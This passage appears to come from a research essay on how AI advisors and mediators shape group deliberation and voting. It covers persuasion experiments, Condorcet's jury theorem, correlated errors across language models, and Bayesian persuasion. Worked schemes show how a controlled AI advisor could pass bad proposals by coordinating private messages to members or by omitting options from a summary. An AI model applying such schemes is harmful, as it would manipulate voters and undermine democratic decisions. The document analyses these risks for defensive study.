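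People may also respond to seeing an AI change its position. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) recruited 480 people in Japan for a conversation in which an AI argued for healthier eating, again a non-political subject. In three of the four conditions, a second AI, called Yuu, joined as a fellow listener and expressed scepticism at first. In two of these, Yuu switched to agreeing with the persuader in the third of five turns, and in the other, it stayed sceptical.

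Among participants who had first had a friendly chat with Yuu, attitudes moved 0.625 points further towards acceptance on a five-point scale when Yuu was persuaded than when it was not. But a persuaded Yuu did not produce significantly more change than having no second AI. A sceptical Yuu had a clearer effect, reducing attitude change by 0.358 points compared with a conversation with the persuader alone.

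The title therefore emphasises the less certain half of the result. Adding a fake convert to a discussion might help a manipulator, but the experiment provides better evidence that a single doubter can limit persuasion. This supports Špecián's faith in assemblies, as long as at least one member is willing to voice doubt. However, an AI posing as a doubter could also keep people from being persuaded by good arguments, as arguably happened with healthy eating.

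### An AI that summarises or mediates

A mediator has a different kind of influence, because members respond to its version of what they said. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. It looks for common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in five steps:

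1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. Members rank the selected statements and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the members choose again.

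*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that an AI mediator was better than human mediators at finding common ground, and that groups were less divided afterwards. Its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After processing critiques of those statements, it tended to give minority views more than proportional weight. Some people would welcome this as protection for minorities, but a group might not know it had happened.

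Finding a statement that people accept also doesn't establish that it is true. If three of five members believe an invented statistic about rent caps, a good summary of their opinions may include it. The participants don't talk to one another directly, so a member who could refute the figure has to rely on the machine to pass on the objection.

A mediator can also set the agenda by deciding which options people compare. Suppose an assembly of 200 is choosing between a rent cap, a housing subsidy and a public building programme, and its members rank them like this:

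| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Cap | Subsidy | Building |
| 65 | Subsidy | Building | Cap |
| 65 | Building | Cap | Subsidy |

If an AI mediator's summary leaves out the building programme as impractical, the cap beats the subsidy by 135 votes to 65, even though 130 of the 200 members prefer the building programme to the cap. If the summary leaves out the cap, the subsidy wins, and if it leaves out the subsidy, the building programme wins. The mediator can therefore decide the result by choosing what to omit, even if every member votes honestly and every sentence in the summary is true.

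In the Habermas Machine, members could use their critiques to ask for the missing option. But each would have to notice alone that it was missing, without hearing that 64 colleagues also had it as their first choice. If an assembly uses AI only to summarise an open debate, members can still notice a missing option by comparing the summary with what they heard.

Even a facilitator with no hidden aim can affect a decision. Parisi and colleagues had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. The task resembled setting a council's budget, though it was not party-political. Each discussion lasted five minutes. In the larger of two studies, groups had either no facilitator, an AI that mainly summarised, or an AI that looked for problems such as hasty agreement.

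The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high without them, but they did change some allocations. The share going to the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising AI and 5.5 points lower with the other one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the figures for individual charities need confirmation.

Transcripts suggest that the AI often repeated and formalised a split that one participant had proposed, even when it was far from what the others wanted. This gave the group a number to start from. In the smaller study, the AI facilitators could also dominate the conversation. GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three participants together wrote about 100.

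Participants still liked the facilitators and often said they made the discussion more inclusive, though speaking turns were no more evenly shared than without them. A council that judged an AI mediator by its members' satisfaction would therefore probably keep it, and would not notice that it was changing how they allocated money. If neutral instructions can shift an allocation by several points, instructions to favour one charity might shift it further, but Parisi and colleagues did not test that.

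*Agora* (2026) cites a list of eleven possible roles for AI in citizens' assemblies, from supporting the agenda to writing consensus statements, and a concern that these tools may concentrate the power to interpret what people said. An experiment in Finland should help separate some of these roles. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes the trial, which University of Turku researchers ran in spring 2026 with about 400 students. The students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education, a policy question close to their own interests.

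The trial independently varied whether AI helped participants learn about the subject and whether it helped integrate their viewpoints. This makes four groups, including one without AI in either role. Comparing them can show whether an AI tutor changes knowledge and attitudes differently from an AI mediator, and whether using both has an additional effect. The abstract gives the design but no results. The trial concerns AI as a useful assistant, so its results will be more relevant to ordinary side effects than to deliberate manipulation.

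### Leaders and party whips

A correction is useful only if it can change the decision. In a group of equals, someone who spots a false figure needs to convince enough colleagues. If a leader has the final say, that person needs to convince the leader, and everyone except the leader may have a career reason to stay quiet. For example, if a minister opens a meeting with a chatbot's answer, an official who disputes it is also contradicting the minister.

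The foreign-policy experiments partly support this concern, since leaders who heard from advisers were no less biased than people who decided alone. But groups of equals did no better, so the results don't show that hierarchy itself was the cause. In a related experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, groups judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals judged it to be, and they revised that judgement less in response to new information. A correction may therefore have less effect after a group has made up its mind than at the start.

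Party whips, the members who enforce the party line, create a stricter form of this problem. Suppose the governing party has 110 of 200 seats and bases a housing bill on an invented statistic. During the debate, an opposition member proves that the figure is false, and 40 government members privately change their minds. In a free vote, the bill would lose by 70 to 130. With the whip in force, it passes by 110 to 90, even though the discussion corrected those members' beliefs.

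A correction would change the result only if it came before the party settled its position. That usually happens in a private meeting without the opposition, which has the strongest reason to look for mistakes. Such a meeting resembles the one-sided groups in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the discussion was poorer and preparing with an AI did not improve it. The risk is lower if party members disagree about housing and feel free to say so, but a leader who treats doubt as disloyalty removes that protection.

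Members of a citizens' assembly have no party whip, so a member who learns that a figure is false can act on that discovery at once. But they have no researchers of their own and depend heavily on the organisers' briefings and facilitators. If a single AI system writes the briefing, answers members' questions and summarises their debate, it can introduce the same slant at every stage, and members may have no other account to compare it with.

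## Do more voters cancel out an AI advisor's errors?

When an assembly votes after a discussion, the vote can remove some of the mistakes that the discussion missed. If eight members support a rent cap because of one misunderstanding and eight others oppose it because of another, their votes cancel out. Špecián relies on this effect to deal with the errors that remain after deliberation. It should work even better among ten million voters than among 200 members, but only if people err in different directions. Correlated errors, which many people make because they relied on the same or similar sources, add votes to the same side.

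### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the result behind this hope in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and *p* is greater than one half. Voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is wrong gives no clue about whether the others are. (Here *p* is a voter's chance of being right, not the share of people persuaded, as in *e* × *p* × (1 − *c*).)

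Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter's probability of being right, *p*, is 0.6, a majority of five voters is right 68% of the time. Among 101 voters, about 61 will be right on average, and chance typically moves that number by about five either way. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right, so it is right about 98% of the time. Among ten million voters, the share who are right will be almost exactly 60%, so the majority is practically never wrong.

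By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right if each voter is more often wrong than right. With *p* at 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. A group can also get worse as it grows if the new members are much less competent than the old ones.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent, because people who have never met may have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and notes that they are abundant. An AI advisor that millions of people consult is a new common cause.

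### One advisor for everyone

A simple model shows what a shared advisor does to the theorem. Each voter follows the advisor with probability *f* and otherwise judges alone. When the advisor is wrong, everyone who follows it is wrong too. A voter is then right only by judging alone and judging correctly, which has a probability of (1 − *f*)*p*. A large majority gets the answer right only if this is more than one half, which means that

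*f* < 1 − 1/(2*p*)

When *p* is 0.6, the limit on *f* is one sixth. The table shows the majority's chance of being right when the advisor is wrong, for one value of *f* below the limit and one above it.

| Voters | No advisor | Wrong advisor, *f* = 0.1 | Wrong advisor, *f* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 0.2% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 99% | Practically 0% |

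Adding voters protects the decision below the limit, where a large enough electorate will outvote the advisor's followers, but it makes failure more certain above the limit. Five voters who rely heavily on a wrong advisor still have a one-in-four chance of getting the answer right by luck, while 1,001 such voters have almost no chance.

An electorate can tolerate more followers of a wrong advisor if its voters are more competent. The limit is 37.5% if *p* is 0.8, but only 2% if *p* is 0.51. Even if voters are never wrong on their own, the majority will be wrong if more than half of them follow the advisor. The 2% limit fits the earlier example of a referendum that would have ended 51 to 49, where a shift of just over one percentage point changes the winner. About half of the 2% who follow the advisor would have voted the wrong way anyway, so they shift the result by only about one point.

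*f* counts only the people whose vote on this question the advisor decides, so it can be smaller than the share who use AI. In the Penta Group survey, 27% of US policymakers said AI informed their perspective on a topic. That is above one sixth, but someone can be informed by an answer and still reject it. In a well-known contest, *f* is probably far below the limit, because voters rarely ask chatbots for voting recommendations. On an obscure ballot measure, more people ask for help, and *p* may be barely above one half, which would lower the limit.

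The model also shows why a good advisor can help a small group and harm a large one. If the advisor is right 90% of the time and *f* is 0.4, the accuracy of five voters' collective decision rises from 68% to 84%, averaged across the cases where the advisor is right and wrong. For 101 voters it falls from 98% to 90%, because together they were already more reliable than the advisor. A large electorate in this position is only as reliable as its advisor, and adding voters doesn't change that.

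High average accuracy also offers little protection if a manipulator chooses when the advisor is wrong. An advisor that is right on 99 votes and slanted on the hundredth would earn people's trust on the first 99, and that trust would raise *f* for the vote the manipulator cares about.

The model assumes that all followers get the same answer, but a sycophantic advisor can give them different ones. If it confirms what users hope, and their hopes are evenly divided, half of its followers will be right. With *p* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.4, each voter is then right with a probability of 0.56, and a majority of 101 is right about 89% of the time. Sycophancy makes this group less reliable, but the majority would be more likely to be wrong than right only if more than 65% of the followers hoped for the wrong answer. An advisor that deliberately chose different messages for different voters would require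 a different model.

### Opinion leaders and correlated votes

Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied this problem using an "opinion leader" who doesn't vote but influences those who do. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) traces the idea to Boland, Proschan and Tong, who in 1989 assumed the leader was exactly as competent as the voters. In 2012, Spiekermann and Goodin allowed the leader to be more or less competent than the voters and worked out how much influence a large group can withstand.

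Later work extended the result to more than two options. The limit is then *d*/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the probability that a voter chooses the correct option minus the probability that they choose the most likely wrong one. With two options, *d* is 2*p* − 1, which gives the same limit as before. Below the limit, a large group will almost certainly choose correctly even if the leader is always wrong.

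Karge also converts the leader's influence into a correlation between votes, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two voters are always right or wrong together. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation is *f* squared. When *f* is at its limit of one sixth, the correlation is about 0.03, so a barely noticeable correlation can defeat a large majority.

The correlation is even smaller if the leader is usually right. By Karge's more general formula, with *p* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.4, it is 0.16 if the leader is right 60% of the time, 0.07 at 90%, and under 0.01 at 99%. In all three cases, a large group fails when the leader is wrong. An assembly checking its past votes for dependence on AI would therefore be least likely to find it if the advisor had been accurate so far.

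*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews research on which correlations between voters do the most damage. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still be right more often than the average voter if correlations are weak enough, and that negative correlations, where one voter tends to be right when another is wrong, improve the result. Marcus Pivato showed in 2017 that very large electorates can still find the truth if the average dependence between voters becomes small as the electorate grows. Thousands of separate mistakes that spread within families and workplaces can therefore cancel out, but a mistake that reaches people across the whole country through the same chatbot won't.

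Braha and de Aguiar also model what happens when people influence one another before voting. A few leaders never change their minds, while the other voters start with no information and repeatedly either copy or oppose someone they meet. This social influence can make the majority less accurate than if each voter had listened only to the leaders, especially in networks where a few people have very many contacts. The voters in this model don't weigh reasons, so it describes the spread of opinions rather than deliberation. But it shows how people who never use a chatbot can pick up its errors from others.

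### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

ChatGPT, Claude and other AI systems often make the same mistakes, and these don't cancel out when people use different systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes may overlap more.

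Legal questions, which lawmakers might well ask, show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of AI models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry roughly as much information as

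*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. Applied to the shared-advisor model, with *f* at 0.4 and an advisor no better than the voters, the formula makes an assembly of 200 worth about six independent voters. An electorate of ten million would be worth hardly more.

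The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% Kohli would have expected from independent models. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. People's errors were less alike, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by the same measure. However, the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, which probably favours human judges. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

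Newer models also fail on the same problems. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail. The estimate rests on few problems, and some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key, since the best of these models seldom fail at such tasks.

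Forecasts are closer to what a lawmaker wants from policy advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions that had since been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, asking all three models added little to asking one.

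Some models of dependence have no safe limit like one sixth. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that a common factor influences every member's judgement and sometimes misleads most of them. Any positive correlation then leaves some risk that the majority will be wrong, however large the committee is. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 AI models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. The correlation was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families and close to 1 between repeated answers from the same model. By their formula, if each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee will be wrong about 14% of the time.

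Choosing models for their differences reduces errors somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Someone who asks several models sees only how their answers divide. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisors will disagree with it about 61% of the time. Such disagreement needn't worry the user. Unanimity is harder to interpret, because the user can't tell whether the advisors are all correct or all wrong. When all nine models agreed in Kohli's main test,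 they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

These studies concern mistakes that models make by default. A slant that one company or deployer adds through a system prompt would normally affect only its own service, as Grok's altered prompt did. If voters use services from several companies, a manipulator who controls one company reaches fewer of them. But planting misleading web pages for AI systems to find could affect several services at once.

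### Are the errors that survive discussion random?

Špecián expects the errors that remain after a debate to be mostly "random and individual-specific". This is plausible when members ask an advisor different questions. A systematic slant also recurs across speeches, giving opponents many chances to notice it.

Discussion may catch individual errors more easily than shared ones. If one member of a 200-member assembly has a wrong figure for average rents, the other 199 have never heard it, and some of them will probably object. If 120 members got the same wrong figure from the same AI, fewer members will probably object.

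Suppose, with invented numbers, that members bring 100 errors to a debate, 70 of them individual and 30 shared. Discussion removes 80% of the individual errors but only 40% of the shared ones. That leaves 14 individual errors and 18 shared ones, so shared errors now make up 56% of the total, up from 30%. The debate removed 68 errors, but most of those left are the kind that voting can't cancel. This is consistent with the foreign-policy experiments, in which discussion did little to reduce shared biases.

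Discussion also makes members' remaining errors more alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as a process in which members start with their own evidence and, in the ideal case, all end up with everyone's. This should make each member more competent, but any flaw in the shared evidence affects them all. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, even an enormous group will be wrong in about one case out of ten.

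There is little evidence yet on whether AI models' shared errors spread to people. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The average forecast moved towards what AI models later predicted, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when few people relied on chatbots. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the AI models, so they had less reason to defer to the models than a council member would have when asking about an unfamiliar bill.

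Špecián's premise is therefore doubtful for an assembly whose members mostly use the same AI advisor. It is more reasonable where few members consult an advisor or where members draw on different evidence. A direct test would record each member's mistakes before and after a debate and count how many members made each mistake.

### Questions with no correct answer

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer regardless of how people vote. A question can have a correct answer that nobody knows yet, such as whether a rent cap would reduce the number of new flats. But whether the town should accept fewer new flats so that existing tenants can stay in their homes is a question of value, and two well-informed members can disagree about it without either being mistaken.

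Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the theorem could apply even if those answers came from values a society had settled on before the vote. In practice, the question voters face is often ambiguous. In a presidential election, some people may be choosing the candidate who would best serve the public, while others choose the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, so a vote can be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

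If a question has no correct answer, *p*, the chance of being right, has no meaning, and there are no errors to cancel out. With more voters, the count measures what people want more precisely, but it doesn't show whether an advisor changed what they want. Condorcet's theorem therefore offers little protection against value imposition.

The formula for the limit still works if *p* stands for the share of members who would support the cap based on their own values. If 60% would support it and each member has a 0.4 probability of following an advisor that opposes it, support falls to 36%. The advisor reverses the decision once *f* exceeds one sixth, as with a factual question. But we can't tell from the theorem whether the reversal is a loss. The members may have heard an honest argument that changed their minds, or the AI's developer may have put its own priorities into the advice.

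Most bills raise both factual questions and contested ones, and an advisor's answer may not separate them. Sasahara and colleagues model only factual questions, and they warn that an AI system can hide legitimate disagreement by treating a contested issue as settled.

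## Does it matter whether an AI speaks to each voter privately or to all in public?

A shared advisor can mislead a whole assembly by giving everyone the same wrong answer. Someone who controls the advisor can also tell different members different things, so that just enough of them vote the desired way. Chatbots make this easy because only one person sees each private conversation, while everyone sees a public message such as a report to the whole chamber.

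Economists study such choices with a theory called Bayesian persuasion (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A "sender" wants a "receiver" to do something. Before learning the facts, the sender commits to a rule for which message to send in which situation. The receiver knows the rule and the sender's motive, and uses both to work out what a message implies. The sender can't falsify the message the rule produces, so it can influence the receiver only through its choice of rule.

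In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing which tests to run and which witnesses to call, the prosecutor can get convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows the investigation was designed to produce them.

### The same message for everyone

Suppose, using the same numbers, that 30 of every 100 proposals before an assembly are good and 70 are bad, and that members can't tell which are which. They vote yes if they think a proposal is at least 50% likely to be good, so without further information they reject all 100. A lobby group that wants every proposal to pass runs an AI advisor that can tell good proposals from bad ones.

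If the advisor publicly reveals the truth, 30 proposals pass. If it instead says "yes" to all 30 good proposals and to 30 of the 70 bad ones, chosen at random, and "no" to the other 40, then 60 pass. Members know that half of the proposals that get a "yes" are good, which is just enough for them to accept. No public rule can get more than 60 passed, because at least half of the proposals that members accept must be good, and only 30 are good.

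This leaves the members no worse off. With no advisor, they make 70 correct decisions, all of them rejections. With the advisor, they also make 70, correctly passing 30 proposals and correctly rejecting 40.

### Different messages for different members

Now suppose the advisor speaks to three members separately, and two votes are enough to pass a proposal. Each member will still follow a "yes" only if at least half of the proposals the advisor recommends to them are good. The advisor can therefore give each member at most 30 false yeses, or 90 in total. A bad proposal needs only two false yeses to pass, so 45 bad proposals can pass.

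For 15 bad proposals, the advisor says "yes" only to the first and second members. For another 15, it says "yes" only to the first and third, and for another 15, only to the second and third. It tells everyone "no" on the remaining 25 bad proposals and "yes" on the 30 good ones. In total, 75 proposals pass.

With *n* members and *k* votes needed to pass a proposal, the largest share that can pass is

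0.3 × (1 + *n*/*k*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. It is a special case of a formula in Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters*, which also covers voters who differ from one another.

| Members and voting rule | Votes needed | Bad proposals passed | All proposals passed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | Any | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 3, simple majority | 2 | 45 | 75 | 55 |
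| 101, simple majority | 51 | 59 | 89 | 41 |
| Very many, simple majority | Just over half | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Any number, unanimity | All | 30 | 60 | 70 |

Under unanimity, a bad proposal passes only if every member receives a false yes, so the advisor gains nothing by sending members different messages. Under simple majority, private messages make the assembly do worse than it would with no advisor, even though each member still votes correctly 70% of the time. The advisor concentrates the members' mistakes on the same proposals, with just enough wrong votes to pass each one. This removes more of the accuracy that Condorcet's theorem predicts for a majority than a shared error does.

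Most of the sender's gain comes with the first few members. The figure is already 80% with five members, so a mass electorate is only slightly more exposed than a committee in this respect.

Private messages get more proposals passed than public ones only if the advisor coordinates them, so that what one member hears depends on what the others hear. If the advisor instead decided by a separate random draw whether to give each member a false yes, about 58 proposals would pass with three members and about 35 with 101, fewer than with public messages.

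### What happens when members compare messages

The three-member scheme fails if members tell one another what they heard. All three hear "yes" only when a proposal is good, so they know it is bad if any of them heard "no". Only the 30 good proposals pass, and the assembly gets all 100 decisions right. A sender who expected members to compare what they heard would go back to the public rule, which lowers the maximum share of proposals passed from 75% to 60%.

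Assembly members can counter conflicting private advice without all meeting. In the assembly of 101, a bad proposal passes when 51 members have heard "yes" and 50 have heard "no". If each member who heard "yes" asks one colleague at random, about half will find a "no" and change their vote, and the proposal will fail by a wide margin. Private messages are more dangerous in a mass electorate because most voters never make such a comparison, not because there are more voters.

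Comparing messages only with allies offers less protection. Suppose 99 members belong to three parties of 33, and members compare messages only within their own party. The sender can give everyone in a party the same message. Each party then behaves like one member of the committee of three, and 75% of proposals pass again. Voters who discuss politics only with family and like-minded friends are vulnerable in the same way if the sender knows who talks to whom.

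Members may also compare messages without learning much. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) considers a round of public announcements before the vote. In one possible equilibrium (a situation in which no member gains by changing only their own behavior), the announcements carry no information and everyone votes on their private message. If members would all agree once they had pooled their information, there is also an equilibrium in which they report truthfully. If they would still disagree, there may be no truthful equilibrium, since a member who wants a different outcome has a reason to misreport. In theory, then, discussion can undo the effect of private messages but may not, and experiments give mixed evidence on how often group discussion corrects an AI's advice.

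Real advice is also harder to compare than a "yes" or a "no". Two members who received different one-sided briefings on rent caps might each think the other had asked a different question.

### Members who consider when their vote matters

So far, members have asked only whether a proposal is likely to be good. More strategic members would also ask when their own vote decides the result. In the committee of three, a member who heard "yes" casts the deciding vote only if one colleague heard "yes" and the other "no". That happens only with bad proposals, because everyone hears "yes" about the good ones. The member should therefore vote no, so the scheme fails even when members don't talk to each other.

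The sender can design a different scheme for such members. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposals are good. The sender tells all three members "yes" on 994 proposals, some good and some bad. On three other good proposals, exactly two members hear "yes", and on three other bad ones, only one does. If the others follow the advice, a member's vote is decisive only when one of them hears "yes" and the other "no". For a member who hears "yes", this happens only on good proposals, so she votes yes. For a member who hears "no", it happens only on bad ones, so she votes no. Everyone therefore has a good reason to follow the advice, and 997 proposals pass.

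Bardhi and Guo prove that a sender can get as close as it likes to certain approval of a project under any voting rule short of unanimity. They assume that voters know the sender's rule for choosing messages, care about the result rather than their own vote, and settle on the equilibrium that suits the sender best. Each voter either gains or loses from the project, and different voters may want different outcomes.

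Under unanimity, they find it makes no difference whether messages are public or private. A yes vote matters only if everyone else also votes yes, so each member acts as if all the others had been advised to vote yes. When members agree on what makes a proposal good, the sender can do no better than if it had to persuade only the most demanding member.

Bardhi and Guo show that approval is also never certain if the evidence shown to each member depends only on how the project affects that member. Under non-unanimous rules, this restriction leaves all voters better off than when the sender can use everyone's situation.

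The scheme for strategic members depends on demanding reasoning. A member who hears "yes" still thinks the proposal is about 70% likely to be bad, and votes for it only because the vote would matter in the rare good cases. An elected politician who has to defend the vote afterwards would probably not reason this way. Members could also easily break the scheme by comparing messages. In the 994 cases where everyone heard "yes", they would learn that the advice contained almost no information and would reject the proposal.

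### A large election with strategic voters

*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) models voters who also have some private information. They choose between two policies, and which one suits most voters depends on an unknown fact. Some voters always support one policy and some always support the other, but neither group is expected to form a majority. If there are enough voters and no sender gives them a message, the majority almost always chooses as it would if everyone knew the fact.

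A large election still produces the result informed voters would choose if the AI sends public messages or draws each voter's private message independently. But if it coordinates the private messages, it can produce any result, including the opposite one.

Mostly truthful messages can produce that opposite result. Usually, everyone receives a correct message about which policy is better. Occasionally, almost everyone receives an empty message and a few receive the opposite of the truth. In the equilibrium that Heese and Lauermann construct, a close election is a sign that this second case has occurred. A voter told that A is better reasons that their vote matters only in a close election, where the message is probably false, and so votes for B. When the message is correct, everyone has received it and reasons the same way, so the worse policy wins.

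The same messages work whatever the voters' exact preferences, and the sender needs almost no ability to commit to a rule. According to the abstract of another version of Heese and Lauermann's paper, the mechanism also works in committees with as few as 15 members. But the theorem shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and the same election can have others. It also assumes that voters reason about what a tie would reveal, which few people in an electorate of ten million are likely to do. Heese and Lauermann acknowledge that this assumption is controversial and give numerical examples in which the method still works when a large share of voters don't reason this way. Their result is better evidence that a bad outcome is possible in principle than that a manipulator could bring one about.

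### When members want different things

Public messages are not always safe. Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a politician who publicly tests a policy before a vote and chooses the test to get the policy approved. In their simplest example, one of three voters gains 1.1 from the policy and the other two lose 1 each, and each voter is equally likely to be the winner.

Suppose three council members from different districts are voting on a new depot that would gain one district 1.1 and lose the other two 1 each. If the members don't know which district would gain, they reject the depot, because each expects to lose 0.3 on average. If they do know, the two losers reject it. But if a politician truthfully announces one district that will not benefit, the other two members each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so both vote yes. The depot then always passes and each member loses 0.3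 on average, even though the announcement was true and everyone heard it.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority, such a politician always leaves a majority of voters no better off, and sometimes worse off. They assume that all voters start with the same beliefs, see the full result of the test and update correctly, and that the politician wants approval whatever the facts. If voters also agree on which facts favour the policy, and would agree on the decision once they knew those facts, they all prefer unanimity to any other rule.

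The reason is that a stricter rule forces the advisor to provide better information. Suppose the three members of the earlier assembly need to be 50%, 60% and 75% sure that a proposal is good before they vote for it, and the advisor speaks publicly. Under majority rule, the advisor has to convince the second member, so it can recommend 20 bad proposals alongside the 30 good ones. Under unanimity, it has to convince the third and can recommend only 10 bad proposals, while the good ones still pass. In more complicated cases, a stricter rule can also block good policies, and voters have to weigh better information against that loss.

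A sender who can speak privately always does at least as well as one who can't, since it can send everybody the same message. At the extreme, private messages guarantee a win where public ones give no chance of winning. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters and three equally likely situations. Each situation has its own pair of voters, who favour the sender's candidate in that situation and oppose them in the other two. The seventh voter always favours the candidate. Each of the first six votes for the candidate only if they are at least two-thirds sure that their own situation is the true one.

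No public message can convince voters from two groups at once, because two situations can't both be two-thirds likely, so the candidate never gets the four votes needed. In private, the sender recommends the candidate to the three voters who will benefit and to one of the other four at random. Any of the first six voters who gets a recommendation can then be exactly two-thirds sure that they will benefit, and the candidate always wins.

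Private schemes are also easier to calculate. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti prove that an efficient algorithm can always find the best private scheme, but that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the best public one unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They assume that the sender knows every voter's preferences and that voters care only about whether their own choice suits them, not about when it is decisive. The result for public messages concerns the hardest cases, so someone could still find a good public message for a small council by trial and error.

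### When one demanding decision-maker is safer than a committee

*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) shows that letting one person decide can be the best defence against a lobbyist, although earlier examples made a lone leader look like the most rewarding target. In the paper's model, committee members agree that good policies should pass and bad ones should not, but some need more certainty than others. A lobbyist who always wants approval can provide any public evidence at no cost. Members can then pay to investigate further on their own before they vote.

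Akkar proves that the best arrangement is to let the most demanding member decide alone. No other voting procedure is better at passing good policies, blocking bad ones or sparing members the work of investigating. The lobbyist has to give this member enough evidence to make further investigation unnecessary, and has no reason to let a good policy fail. The result also holds if the lobbyist can speak to members privately.

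In the earlier assembly, replacing the 101 members with one who needs to be 50% sure reduces the number of bad proposals passed from 59 to 30. If that member needs to be 75% sure, only 10 pass. The improvement comes partly from the higher standard and partly because the advisor can no longer play members off against each other.

The conclusion depends on the lobbyist being able to produce whatever evidence is needed. Akkar gives a counterexample in which the lobbyist can choose between only two tests. The more demanding of two members passes 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones. The other passes every good policy but blocks only a third of the bad ones, so neither is better in every respect. Akkar also assumes the equilibrium that the lobbyist likes best, and notes that members might investigate more in other equilibria.

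The lobbyist's goal also matters. Someone who needs a lot of evidence to approve a rent cap may need very little to reject one, which helps a landlords' association that opposes the cap. Unanimity has the same weakness, because a single "no" blocks a proposal. Suppose the numbers are reversed, so that 70 of 100 proposals are good. Three members would normally approve them all, but the association wants them stopped. Each member can receive 30 false noes, or 90 in total, which is enough to block all 70 good proposals along with the 30 bad ones. A single decision-maker would block only 60, made up of 30 good proposals and the 30 bad ones.

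The theorem supports giving a decision to the person who is hardest to convince, Akkar's demanding member. Political systems rarely choose leaders that way, and a head of government who already favours a policy is the opposite of that member.

### How far a chatbot resembles the sender

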